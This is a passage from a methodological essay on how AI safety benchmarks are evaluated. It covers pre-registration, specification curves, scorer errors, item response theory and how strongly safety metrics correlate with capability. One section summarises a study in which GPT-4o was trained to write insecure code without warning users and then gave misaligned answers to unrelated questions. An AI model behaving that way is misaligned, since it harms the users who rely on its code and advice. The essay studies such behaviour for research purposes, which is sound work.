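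Beyer and colleagues acknowledge a practical reason for small tests. One widely used attack needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) per prompt, and many university groups don't have enough compute to run it on a full dataset. But when each paper chooses its own subset, later researchers have to rerun every older method to make a fair comparison, which increases the total compute used. Beyer and colleagues propose that each new dataset come with a small fixed subset for development, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims and report the uncertainty.

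## Pre-registered experiments and specification curves

A team that fixes its metrics, tests and margins before collecting data can't choose a pass rule to suit the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports one of the largest safety experiments of this kind. It tested whether a model's safety benchmark scores carry over when the model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that adds extra steps, such as checking a draft before answering. Developers usually run these benchmarks on the model directly, but many products use a scaffold.

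### The design

Gringras compared direct use with three scaffolds:

- ReAct has the model reason for up to five rounds before it answers.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content in the first copy's answer, which the first copy then revises.
- Map-reduce has the model split a task into parts, work on each part separately and combine the results.

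Six models answered the same 2,617 questions directly and inside each scaffold. Of these, 800 came from the bias benchmark BBQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Another 500 tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. The last 500 came from XSTest and the similar OR-Bench, and mixed unsafe requests with harmless ones that look dangerous. The first three sets are multiple-choice, so a program could score them, while a judge model scored the fourth. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

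The registration specified the hypotheses, scoring, statistical tests and an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, which Gringras considers the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The analysis tested whether each scaffold differed from direct use, with Holm's correction for three comparisons, and whether the two were equivalent within the margin. The paper came out in March 2026, and Gringras had substantially revised it by October.

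### Significantly worse, yet equivalent

Map-reduce lowered the pooled safety score, the share of all answers that counted as safe, by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer for about every 14 questions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the score by about 0.8 points. Both of these small losses were statistically significant, but both scaffolds were also equivalent to direct use within the margin.

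The two verdicts are compatible because the significance test rules out a difference of exactly zero, while the equivalence test rules out a difference of 2 points or more. For the multi-agent scaffold, the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to −0.2 points, which excludes both zero and −2. The loss is therefore probably real but, if 2 points is the right margin, probably too small to matter.

Showing that a loss is both statistically significant and equivalent to zero takes a lot of data. With a tenth as many questions, the interval would be about 3.2 times as wide, running from roughly −2.9 to +1.2 (calculated here), and the loss would be neither. Both scaffolds fail a rule that requires "no significant loss" but pass a non-inferiority rule with a 2-point margin. Judging by the published intervals, they would fail the non-inferiority rule with a 1-point margin.

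The statistical significance of the small losses depends on the method of analysis and on the inclusion of one model. The 95% interval accounts for every configuration having faced the same questions. An analysis that treats the answers as independent gives the multi-agent scaffold an interval from −1.8 to +0.1, which includes zero. Neither small loss is significant without Claude Opus 4.6. That model deserves a separate check because Gringras built most of the testing software with its help.

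### The same results by benchmark

The pooled score is a weighted score, and the weights come from the number of questions in each benchmark. The table shows the changes it combines, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

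Only 4 of these 12 changes are equivalent to zero within the margin. Three are ReAct's, and the fourth is the multi-agent scaffold's change on XSTest and OR-Bench. The multi-agent scaffold is equivalent to direct use overall because its loss on BBQ roughly cancels its gains on sycophancy and TruthfulQA. A pooled equivalence test therefore can't replace a floor or a non-inferiority test on each benchmark.

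The published changes and intervals in this table can be used to calculate which scaffolds would pass under other rules. Each scaffold scores higher on exactly two of the four benchmarks, so all three would pass a rule that requires a higher score on at least two, even though map-reduce loses 19 points on TruthfulQA. If the two gains must be significant, only the multi-agent scaffold passes, because map-reduce has one significant gain and ReAct has none. All three fail a rule that requires non-inferiority on all four benchmarks, since ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are each non-inferior on three and map-reduce on two.

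Even the benchmark scores combine different kinds of error. Some BBQ questions can be answered from the information given, while for others the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. The multi-agent scaffold lowered accuracy on the answerable questions from 84.9% to 67.9% and raised it on the others from 96.8% to 98.6%. Its lower bias score therefore reflects mostly a loss of correct answers, along with a slight improvement in avoiding unfounded ones.

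A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the review instructions can cause such a loss. Aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and up to 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. Models often switched their answer to "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer.

Map-reduce's gain on XSTest and OR-Bench needs similarly careful interpretation, because the model should answer three quarters of those requests. In the March version, Llama 4 refused 88.1% of unsafe prompts when used directly and 62.3% under map-reduce. Because unsafe prompts are a quarter of the set, that drop lowers the combined score by only 6.5 points, and a rise of 8.6 percentage points in the share of harmless requests answered would offset it (calculated here).

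### Why map-reduce lost so many points

Map-reduce often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the model had to solve its part without seeing them. Gringras traced 423 of the calls in which a model worked on one part of a task and found option markers in only 8, although about half of the original questions had them.

To test how much this mattered, Gringras put the options back for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions per model and reran five models. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so restoring them recovered (186 − 157)/(189 − 157) = 91% of its loss. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of theirs, and Llama 4 recovered none.

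These models score lower when run in this form of map-reduce, but much of the loss on these two benchmarks seems to come from missing information, so the lower scores don't show that map-reduce makes a model's values worse. Restoring the options also changed the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the 7.3 points came from the lost options.

Question format can change scores by far more than the 2-point margin. In a separate study, five models answered matched questions in multiple-choice and free-response formats. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% for multiple-choice and 53.3% for free-response. Part of that gap may come from scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the free-response ones. Still, a finding that two systems are equivalent within 2 points applies only to the format tested.

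### Opposite effects on two models

Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Opus (from 49.0% to 32.2%) and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4 (from 11.0% to 29.8%). The pooled sycophancy score rose by only 0.2 points, so a developer using Opus who relied on it would miss a serious drop.

An exploratory analysis in the paper suggests a possible reason. The sycophancy questions describe a user, often including the user's political views, and map-reduce sometimes copied those views into the smaller questions it created. The final answers were sycophantic 60.3% of the time when it copied none of these details and 85.3% of the time when it copied at least two. In the March version, Opus copied them for about half of the questions and Llama 4 for about a quarter.

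The same scaffold can therefore pass for one model and fail for another under any rule that includes sycophancy. Averaging over models makes sense for estimating the effect on a typical model, but a team deploying one model needs that model's results.

### Specification curves

Pre-registration commits researchers to one analysis, which may not be the best one. A specification curve instead plots the results from every combination of a listed set of defensible analysis choices, ordered from lowest to highest. If nearly all the results agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on which analysis the researcher picked.

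Gringras listed 29 choices, covering scoring, statistical models, data, the cleaning of responses and the configuration of the systems. The primary curve varies three of them:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | All, without sycophancy, or without XSTest and OR-Bench |
| Models | All, without Opus, or without DeepSeek |
| Answers the program could not read | Count as unsafe, or exclude |

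This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. In the March version, map-reduce significantly reduced safety in all 18, with odds ratios from 0.52 to 0.73 (an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of a safe answer). An exploratory curve covered 384 specifications, varying nine choices on five models, and map-reduce's effect was significant in 92.6% of them. The harm to the pooled score is therefore robust.

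The third choice can reverse the direction of a result for a single model. If unreadable answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro count as unsafe, ReAct lowers the model's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 1.6 points. If they are left out, ReAct raises the score by 0.6 points. Both treatments are defensible, since a product that gives unreadable answers has failed its user, but an unreadable answer isn't evidence of bias or flattery.

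A specification curve can't reveal a mistake that all its specifications share. The first version of the primary curve used standard errors that ignored that each question was repeated across configurations. When Gringras corrected them, 13 of the 54 comparisons (18 specifications for each of three scaffolds) changed from not significant to significant, although the estimates stayed the same. Eleven of the 13 were losses under ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold.

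### Why the multi-agent scaffold usually looks helpful

The multi-agent scaffold improves safety in 285 of the 384 exploratory specifications (74.2%), even though the main estimate is a loss of 0.8 points. Gringras does not explain the discrepancy, but the results for individual benchmarks and models suggest two likely causes.

The first is the weight of BBQ, the only benchmark on which the multi-agent scaffold does much worse. Each configuration has about 4,800 answers on BBQ, 2,500 on sycophancy, 4,902 on TruthfulQA and 3,000 on XSTest and OR-Bench. Weighting the unrounded changes by these numbers reproduces the main estimate (calculated from the published figures):

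(4,800 × −7.55 + 2,500 × 2.06 + 4,902 × 4.13 + 3,000 × −0.48)/15,202 = −0.8

Without BBQ, the same calculation gives

(2,500 × 2.06 + 4,902 × 4.13 + 3,000 × −0.48)/10,402 = +2.3

Any specification that drops BBQ or gives it much less weight will therefore tend to favour the multi-agent scaffold. None of the 18 primary specifications drops BBQ. They leave out either sycophancy, on which the scaffold helps, or XSTest and OR-Bench, on which it makes little difference.

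The second likely cause is the choice of models. The exploratory curve covers five models, probably the five in the original registration, which did not include Mistral Large 2. In the March version, the multi-agent scaffold changed the six models' scores by +0.6, −3.2, +3.7, −3.9, −1.2 and +0.3 points, an average of −0.6. Without Mistral's −3.9, the average is 0.04. An estimate so close to zero can easily become positive when other choices change.

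The 384 specifications reanalyse largely the same answers, and their number depends on which options the researcher listed, so 74.2% is not the probability that the multi-agent scaffold helps. Adding specifications that exclude BBQ would raise the percentage without providing new evidence. The curve does show that the sign of the small average effect depends on the analysis, which the equivalence verdict also suggests.

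### When the scorer creates the finding

Many studies detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Gringras compared a keyword scorer of this kind with a judge model on 168 responses to borderline requests. The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings:

| Finding | Keyword scorer | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in over-refusal under map-reduce | 32.1 points | 1.2 points |
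| Change in exact agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Partial calls that leaked harmful information | 39.3% | 4.4% |

The main problem was that the keyword scorer counted long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance. Scaffolds tend to produce longer answers, so the error affected the configurations differently and looked like an effect of the scaffold.

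The registration specified scoring by a judge model, but an early draft of the paper used keywords instead. The written plan made this departure visible, and the published versions returned to the registered method. Judge models can also be wrong. When a second model rescored a sample for the March version, it agreed only moderately with the original XSTest scores (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

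Gringras found another error only by reading the raw responses next to their scores. Neither a registration nor a specification curve would have caught it. In a side test of commercial scaffolds, the program that extracted multiple-choice answers sometimes read the "I" in "I can determine" as answer option I. This produced a 48-point gap between two products. Fixing the error reduced the gap to 15 points, some of which still came from formatting.

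### Is one overall score reliable?

Gringras also estimated whether averaging the four benchmarks gives a trustworthy ranking of models. The estimate comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing that studies how much a person's score would change with a different exam. Here the models take the place of the people, and the benchmarks and scaffolds take the place of the exams. The reliability of the average is

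G = V/(V + E)

where V is the variance in the models' underlying average scores and E is the variance that comes from which benchmarks and scaffolds happen to be in the test. G is 1 if other benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models in the same way, and 0 if the observed differences come entirely from the selection.

The estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The published V is about 0.00069, so E must be 0.00069 × (1/0.251 − 1) = 0.0021. Their square roots are standard deviations: about 2.6 points for the differences between models' underlying averages, and about 4.5 points for the shift in a model's average due to the choice of tests. Most of that shift arises because different benchmarks favour different models.

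More benchmarks would raise the reliability. The paper projects 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds. If E keeps shrinking in inverse proportion to the number of benchmarks, reaching 0.70 would take about 28 benchmarks (calculated here).

The interval is wide partly because Gemini has no usable sycophancy results, which leaves only five models in the estimate. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and a method that can handle Gemini's missing results gives 0.37. The estimate is 0.00 with the data before exclusions. The intervals for these three estimates also start at zero and extend to at least 0.75.

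The figure is therefore consistent with the composite being useless or very reliable. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a deployment decision on a single composite score. That caution is sensible for these data because they don't show that the composite is reliable, but they don't prove that it is unreliable either. A developer who wants to rely on such a score would have to show that it is reliable.

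The figure doesn't rule out every use of a weighted score either. It concerns whether a ranking of models would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds. A hospital that cares about exactly these four benchmarks, and has reasons for its weights, doesn't need the ranking to carry over. G can also be low when a scaffold's effect on the pooled score is estimated precisely, as with the 7.3-point loss under map-reduce.

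The paper also reports that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variance in whether an answer is safe, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. Single yes-or-no answers vary so much that even large effects explain little of the variance. If roughly three quarters of all answers are safe, losses of 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 7.3 percentage points in four equally large groups account for about 0.45% of the variance (calculated here). The 0.5% figure is therefore consistent with one scaffold substantially reducing safety.

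### Departures from the plan

The experiment differed from its registration in several ways:

- The plan gave ReAct a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, but in the experiment it had no tools.
- The multi-agent scaffold got up to two rounds of revision instead of one.
- A configuration error limited all systems to 1,024 tokens of output, although the plan allowed the scaffolds 2,048.
- Gringras added Mistral Large 2 to the five registered models.
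- The main analysis used only the short versions of the prompts.
- The registered statistical model failed to produce a stable answer, so a simpler regression replaced it.
- The plan called for about 1,000 to 2,000 specifications in the specification curve, and the paper has 18 primary and 384 exploratory ones.

The token limit could have affected the comparison, since scaffolds generate more text and a limit can cut an answer short. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a blog post by Gringras from early 2026, describes how three government institutes got different results from the same mathematics test on the same model, and traced the discrepancy to token limits and to how their programs read the answers. The lack of tools mainly limits how widely the result applies, because a ReAct system that can search the web may behave differently.

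The registration also made failed predictions visible. Gringras had predicted that the multi-agent scaffold would make models refuse more harmless requests, but they refused fewer. TruthfulQA was expected to show no effect of scaffolding but showed the largest loss. Safety was expected to decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex, but it stayed almost flat and then dropped at map-reduce. The blog post credits pre-registration with keeping these predictions from being quietly rearranged after the fact.

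### What changed between versions

Several headline figures changed between March and October 2026, although the effect of map-reduce on the pooled score stayed the same:

| Result | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Scored answers | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Map-reduce, pooled | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| ReAct, pooled | −0.7, significant | −0.8, significant |
| Multi-agent, pooled | −0.6, not significant | −0.8, significant |
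| Map-reduce on sycophancy | +2.5, significant | +0.2, equivalence not shown |
| BBQ, open answers compared with multiple-choice | +16.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Composite reliability | 0.000 (0 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0 to 0.879) |

Most of the removed answers were Gemini's answers on sycophancy. The program could not read 70.5% of these and had counted them as sycophantic. In the March version, Gemini's score had risen by 13.0 points under map-reduce, while the other five models' changes averaged +0.4 (calculated from the published scores). The claim that map-reduce reduces sycophancy on average therefore depended on Gemini's result.

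Such answers were excluded for a good reason, but only after the results were known, and the exclusion helped make the multi-agent scaffold's loss statistically significant. Pre-registration lets readers see that the analysis changed and check which conclusions changed with it, though it doesn't prevent such changes.

The revision also weakened two claims of confirmation. The March version presented the follow-up on review instructions as a confirmatory trial with 300 new questions per benchmark. According to the October version, all 600 questions were already in the main dataset, and the results are only descriptive because the analysis did not apply the registered tests. The blog post reported that the study of answer formats passed 15 of 18 pre-specified checks and partly passed the other three. The October version describes many of those checks as exploratory and reports no established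 record that their decision rules were registered.

### Selected questions and registered questions

The choice of questions can affect a result as much as the analysis of the answers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions selected for the main results, compared with about 6% on a larger, pre-registered set.

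Both numbers support the claim that the training caused broad misalignment. The selected questions mainly show that the model can give misaligned answers, while the registered ones better indicate how often it does so on questions nobody picked for their results. Even 6% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote the registered questions to look for misalignment.

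The study also applied a pass rule to each answer, counting it as misaligned only if the judge model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps a damaged model's nonsense from counting as misalignment.

A joint threshold does not settle how to count incoherent answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are incoherent and 12 are coherent but misaligned. The misalignment rate is 12% of all answers but 20% of the coherent ones. If a safety method makes more answers incoherent, the rate among all answers can fall even though the model is no better aligned. Researchers should therefore pre-register the denominator with the thresholds and report the share of incoherent answers separately.

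### The proposal to register experiments with AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes making registration standard for studies that treat AI models as participants in behavioural experiments. These studies involve many defensible choices, and repeating them costs very little. A psychologist has to recruit and pay new participants to try another design, but an AI researcher can try another prompt in seconds for a few cents, and readers of the final paper will not know about the extra attempts.

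Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary first number influence an estimate. The experiment covered 2,430 specifications, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The results varied from reverse anchoring to effects well above the usual human range. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

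Gringras's curve comes mostly from reanalysing one set of answers, but Vaccaro also varied the models and the questions. The wide range in Vaccaro's curve may therefore partly reflect real differences in how prone the models are to anchoring. It is misleading only when a paper reports a favourable part of it as the whole.

The proposed template asks researchers to record, before the main data collection:

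- the exact model versions, settings and full text of the prompts;
- how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result;
- the judge model and its prompt, if they use one;
- how they will treat refusals, unreadable answers and retries;
- every variant they will use to test robustness, with a commitment to report them all.

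For a safety method measured on several metrics, the rule for interpretation is the pass rule. The template also allows plans in stages. For example, a team might plan to use harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%, as long as it registers that rule before running the pilot.

One objection to pre-registration is that researchers have discovered some of the most important model behaviours by accident, and a strict plan might discourage them from following up a surprise. Vaccaro accepts the concern but replies that registration allows exploration as long as researchers label the findings as exploratory. They can then test a surprising finding in a second, registered study. A finding that survives this test is more credible than one that researchers imply they had expected.

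The economist John Horton and colleagues also object that registration has little point when anyone can repeat an experiment in 30 seconds for a dollar. Vaccaro argues that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can easily search for a favourable specification. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones. Researchers could still explore first and register afterwards. Those who use the template are asked to disclose their pilot tests, which makes such deception riskier but can't rule it out.

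Gringras's study supports Vaccaro's reply about exploration, but also shows how hard it is to follow in practice. The discovery that answer options were being lost was unplanned, and it changed the meaning of the main result. If the plan had forbidden further analysis, readers would have thought that map-reduce makes models less safe in general. But the follow-up on review instructions reused questions from the main dataset, so it could not provide the independent confirmation that Vaccaro's reply relies on. That confirmation requires a second study that uses new questions and applies the tests it registered.

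## How many separate things a set of safety benchmarks measures

A 4-of-5 rule counts each metric as a separate piece of evidence. If all five measure how readily a model refuses, four successes are closer to one piece of evidence counted four times. Researchers find out how many separate things a set of benchmarks measures by testing many models on all of them and looking at which scores rise and fall together.

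### Item response theory

A benchmark normally gives a model one number, the share of its items (questions or prompts) that the model passes. Item response theory, a method from human exams, also uses the pattern of passes and failures. It assumes that each test-taker has an underlying ability and that items differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a model with ability θ passes an item is

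1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a safety benchmark, a model passes an item by giving the response that the benchmark rewards, and its "ability" is its tendency to do so. The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination a controls how quickly that chance changes around b. For an item with difficulty 1 and a = 2, a model with ability 0 passes 12% of the time and one with ability 2 passes 88%. If a = 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so the result is much weaker evidence of which model has the higher ability.

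In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, applied this method to the results of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, which gave each model eight abilities. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among the eight abilities. A benchmark "loads" on a factor if its scores follow that factor closely.

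One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. On a standard measure of fit, for which 0.95 is the usual minimum, two factors reached 0.88 and three reached 0.97. The researchers chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language model as judge |
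| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusals of harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answers to harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more of these harmless ones too. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm is related to it but distinct (0.65).

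The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. In a second analysis, which used all the items at once, adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fitting. A third helped about half as much, and a fourth only a little. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

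The factors also coincide exactly with the types of scorer in the table's last column. Do-Not-Answer is a refusal benchmark, yet it groups with TruthfulQA and not with HarmBench. Some of the structure may therefore come from the scorers instead of the models' behaviour. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge, as far as their formats allow, would help to separate the two explanations.

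### One benchmark can also measure several things

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the four parts of HELM Safety that plausibly measure refusals of harmful requests. Three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94% across the models. A saturated metric adds little to a k-of-n rule, because even a good method can barely improve the score. In a dominance rule, it usually adds a tie or a small change that could be noise.

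Only HarmBench's results varied enough to analyse, and a single ability did not explain them well. Stewart and colleagues held out a fifth of the responses from 81 language models and tried to predict them. The basic one-ability statistical model gave the true outcomes an average probability of 63%, and the best one-ability model gave them 72%. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with a longer context and requests for copyrighted text reached 77% (geometric means, calculated from the published log-losses). A safety method could therefore raise a language model's HarmBench score by making it refuse to reproduce song lyrics, without making it any better at refusing to help with weapons.

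### Safety scores that follow general ability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the best-known case for this. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted combination along which the models differed most. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. Among the chat models they tested, the correlations included:

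| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising what is morally acceptable) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | −0.37 |
| Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity (lacking hazardous knowledge) | −0.88 |

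Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general ability or to the computing power used in training. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. A bigger model could therefore meet a pass rule's thresholds on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and the answerable BBQ questions without any safety work.

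*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, reached a similar result without deciding in advance which benchmarks measured capability. It used a version of item response theory that allows several abilities at once, and analysed 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of them from a safety suite. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The table gives the correlations for some of the benchmarks. The published safety values are negative for benchmarks such as HarmBench, but the direction of such a dimension is arbitrary, so the table reverses their signs to make positive mean safer.

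| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ scores follow the reasoning dimension and have almost no relation to the safety dimension. This fits the scaffolding experiment, where BBQ scores dropped mainly because models gave wrong answers to answerable questions. By contrast, a method can improve a model's WMDP score by making the model more ignorant in general. XSTest, with its mix of prompts, follows both dimensions about equally.

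Ai2's analysis covers only models released by March 2025, and Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, included no reasoning tests, so they can't tell how much of their truthfulness factor is general ability.

Other work suggests that the link between capability and safety depends heavily on the benchmark and the models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a general measure of quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.08 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks in 21 models, and 0.34 in an expanded set of 41. Ren and colleagues had found only negative correlations for jailbreaks.

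Correlations between benchmarks are especially unreliable when they are based on only a few models. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks for AI agents across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

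### The effective number of metrics

A simple formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra metrics. Suppose n metrics have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent metrics would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of metrics:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging eight metrics with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6 reduces variance as much as averaging 8/(1 + 7 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent ones. Adding more metrics with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or about 1.7.

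If the correlations differ, their average can replace r. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report average correlations for several groups of benchmarks, which give these effective numbers (calculated from the published correlations):

| Group | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 3/2.56 = 1.2 |
| Five harm benchmarks | 0.57 | 5/3.28 = 1.5 |
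| All eight benchmarks, none reversed | 0.10 | 8/1.70 = 4.7 |

The formula describes how much an average varies, so the last figure doesn't show that the eight benchmarks measure nearly five separate things. Their average correlation is low partly because positive and negative correlations cancel out. Factor analysis is a better tool for counting the separate things they measure.

High correlation between metrics helps when the goal is to measure one trait precisely. A composite of eight metrics that correlate with each other at 0.6 measures their shared trait with a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r) = 4.8/5.2 = 0.92, where 1 is perfect (the composite in the scaffolding study had an estimated reliability of 0.251). The problem arises when a team presents the eight results as evidence about eight separate traits.

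### How to make 5-of-5 easy

Choosing metrics from a single factor makes even the strictest counting rule much easier to meet. Suppose we draw two models at random from a large population with normally distributed scores. The table shows how often one of the two is ahead on all five metrics (calculated here):

| Correlation between every pair of metrics | One model ahead on all five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
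| 0.57, the average for the five harm benchmarks | 38% |
| 0.89, as between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 69% |

A team whose new model is somewhat stricter than its old one could therefore pick five refusal benchmarks and have a good chance of passing all five.

The choice of metrics can matter more than their number. In the same calculation, one of two randomly chosen models beats the other on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench about 85% of the time. For HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, this happens only about 25% of the time, because stricter models tend to do better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard. Either pair can support a claim of "better on two of two", but that result is much harder to achieve on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard by changing strictness alone.

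Fixing this by keeping one benchmark per factor could make the rule worse. OR-Bench-Hard belongs to the same factor as HarmBench, so a team might drop it as redundant and lose its only check on over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scores before averaging makes the average of all eight benchmarks easier to estimate from a few items, but the reversed score rewards needless refusals. A better approach is to combine benchmarks that correlate positively and reward the same behaviour, and to keep separate any that measure its unwanted effects. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would then count as one success, and OR-Bench-Hard would have its own floor or non-inferiority margin.

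### Correlation across models is not correlation of effects

All these analyses compare different models, whereas a pass rule for a safety method usually compares a model with and without the method. The two comparisons can give different results. The 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores may exist because some developers train their models to be stricter than others do. A new method that raises one score won't necessarily raise the other.

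The correlation between two measures can depend heavily on what is being compared. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), across ten models in ten languages, higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so most of the original relationship came from differences between models and between languages. In *BenchScope* (2026), the correlation between two reasoning benchmarks changed sign, from about 0.5 across 4,576 models to −0.64 in a subset of 188.

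A metric that correlates highly with capability can still be used to test a safety method in a controlled comparison. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are and depends on both accuracy and calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right). Across chat models, the score correlates with accuracy at 0.96, so it is a poor guide to which model is better calibrated. But when researchers compare calibration techniques on one model whose accuracy stays the same, the score may isolate calibration well. Ren and colleagues caution that norms such as holding the model constant have historically been weak, because later researchers ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular.

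Some direct evidence shows that similar metrics can move in opposite directions. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on school mathematics problems. By the end of training, it gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of clearly harmful prompts from the BeaverTails benchmark. The same scorer judged both sets. Whether training appeared to make the model less safe therefore depended on which benchmark was used.

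### The experiment that would settle it

Measuring how a method's effects move together requires repeated training. A team would train several pairs of models, each with one model that uses the method and one that doesn't, vary the random seed from pair to pair, and record the change on every metric. For one method, the change on metric j in pair s is

dⱼₛ = eⱼ + uⱼₛ

where eⱼ is the method's average effect on the metric and uⱼₛ is the luck of that pair of runs. The correlation of the u terms between metrics shows whether one lucky run raises several scores at once, which affects how often a k-of-n rule passes a useless method. Repeating the experiment with many methods would show whether the e terms are correlated too, meaning that methods that improve one metric usually improve another. If they are, a second success adds little to what the first one already revealed about the method.

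No published study appears to have done this for safety training as of December 2026, though several have done part of it:

- *DACE* (2026) compares two safety-training methods on several benchmarks, with three training runs of each on one model. Its lead of 12.8 points on one jailbreak test is far larger than the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was at most 1.6 points. But three runs are too few to estimate a correlation, which would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level.
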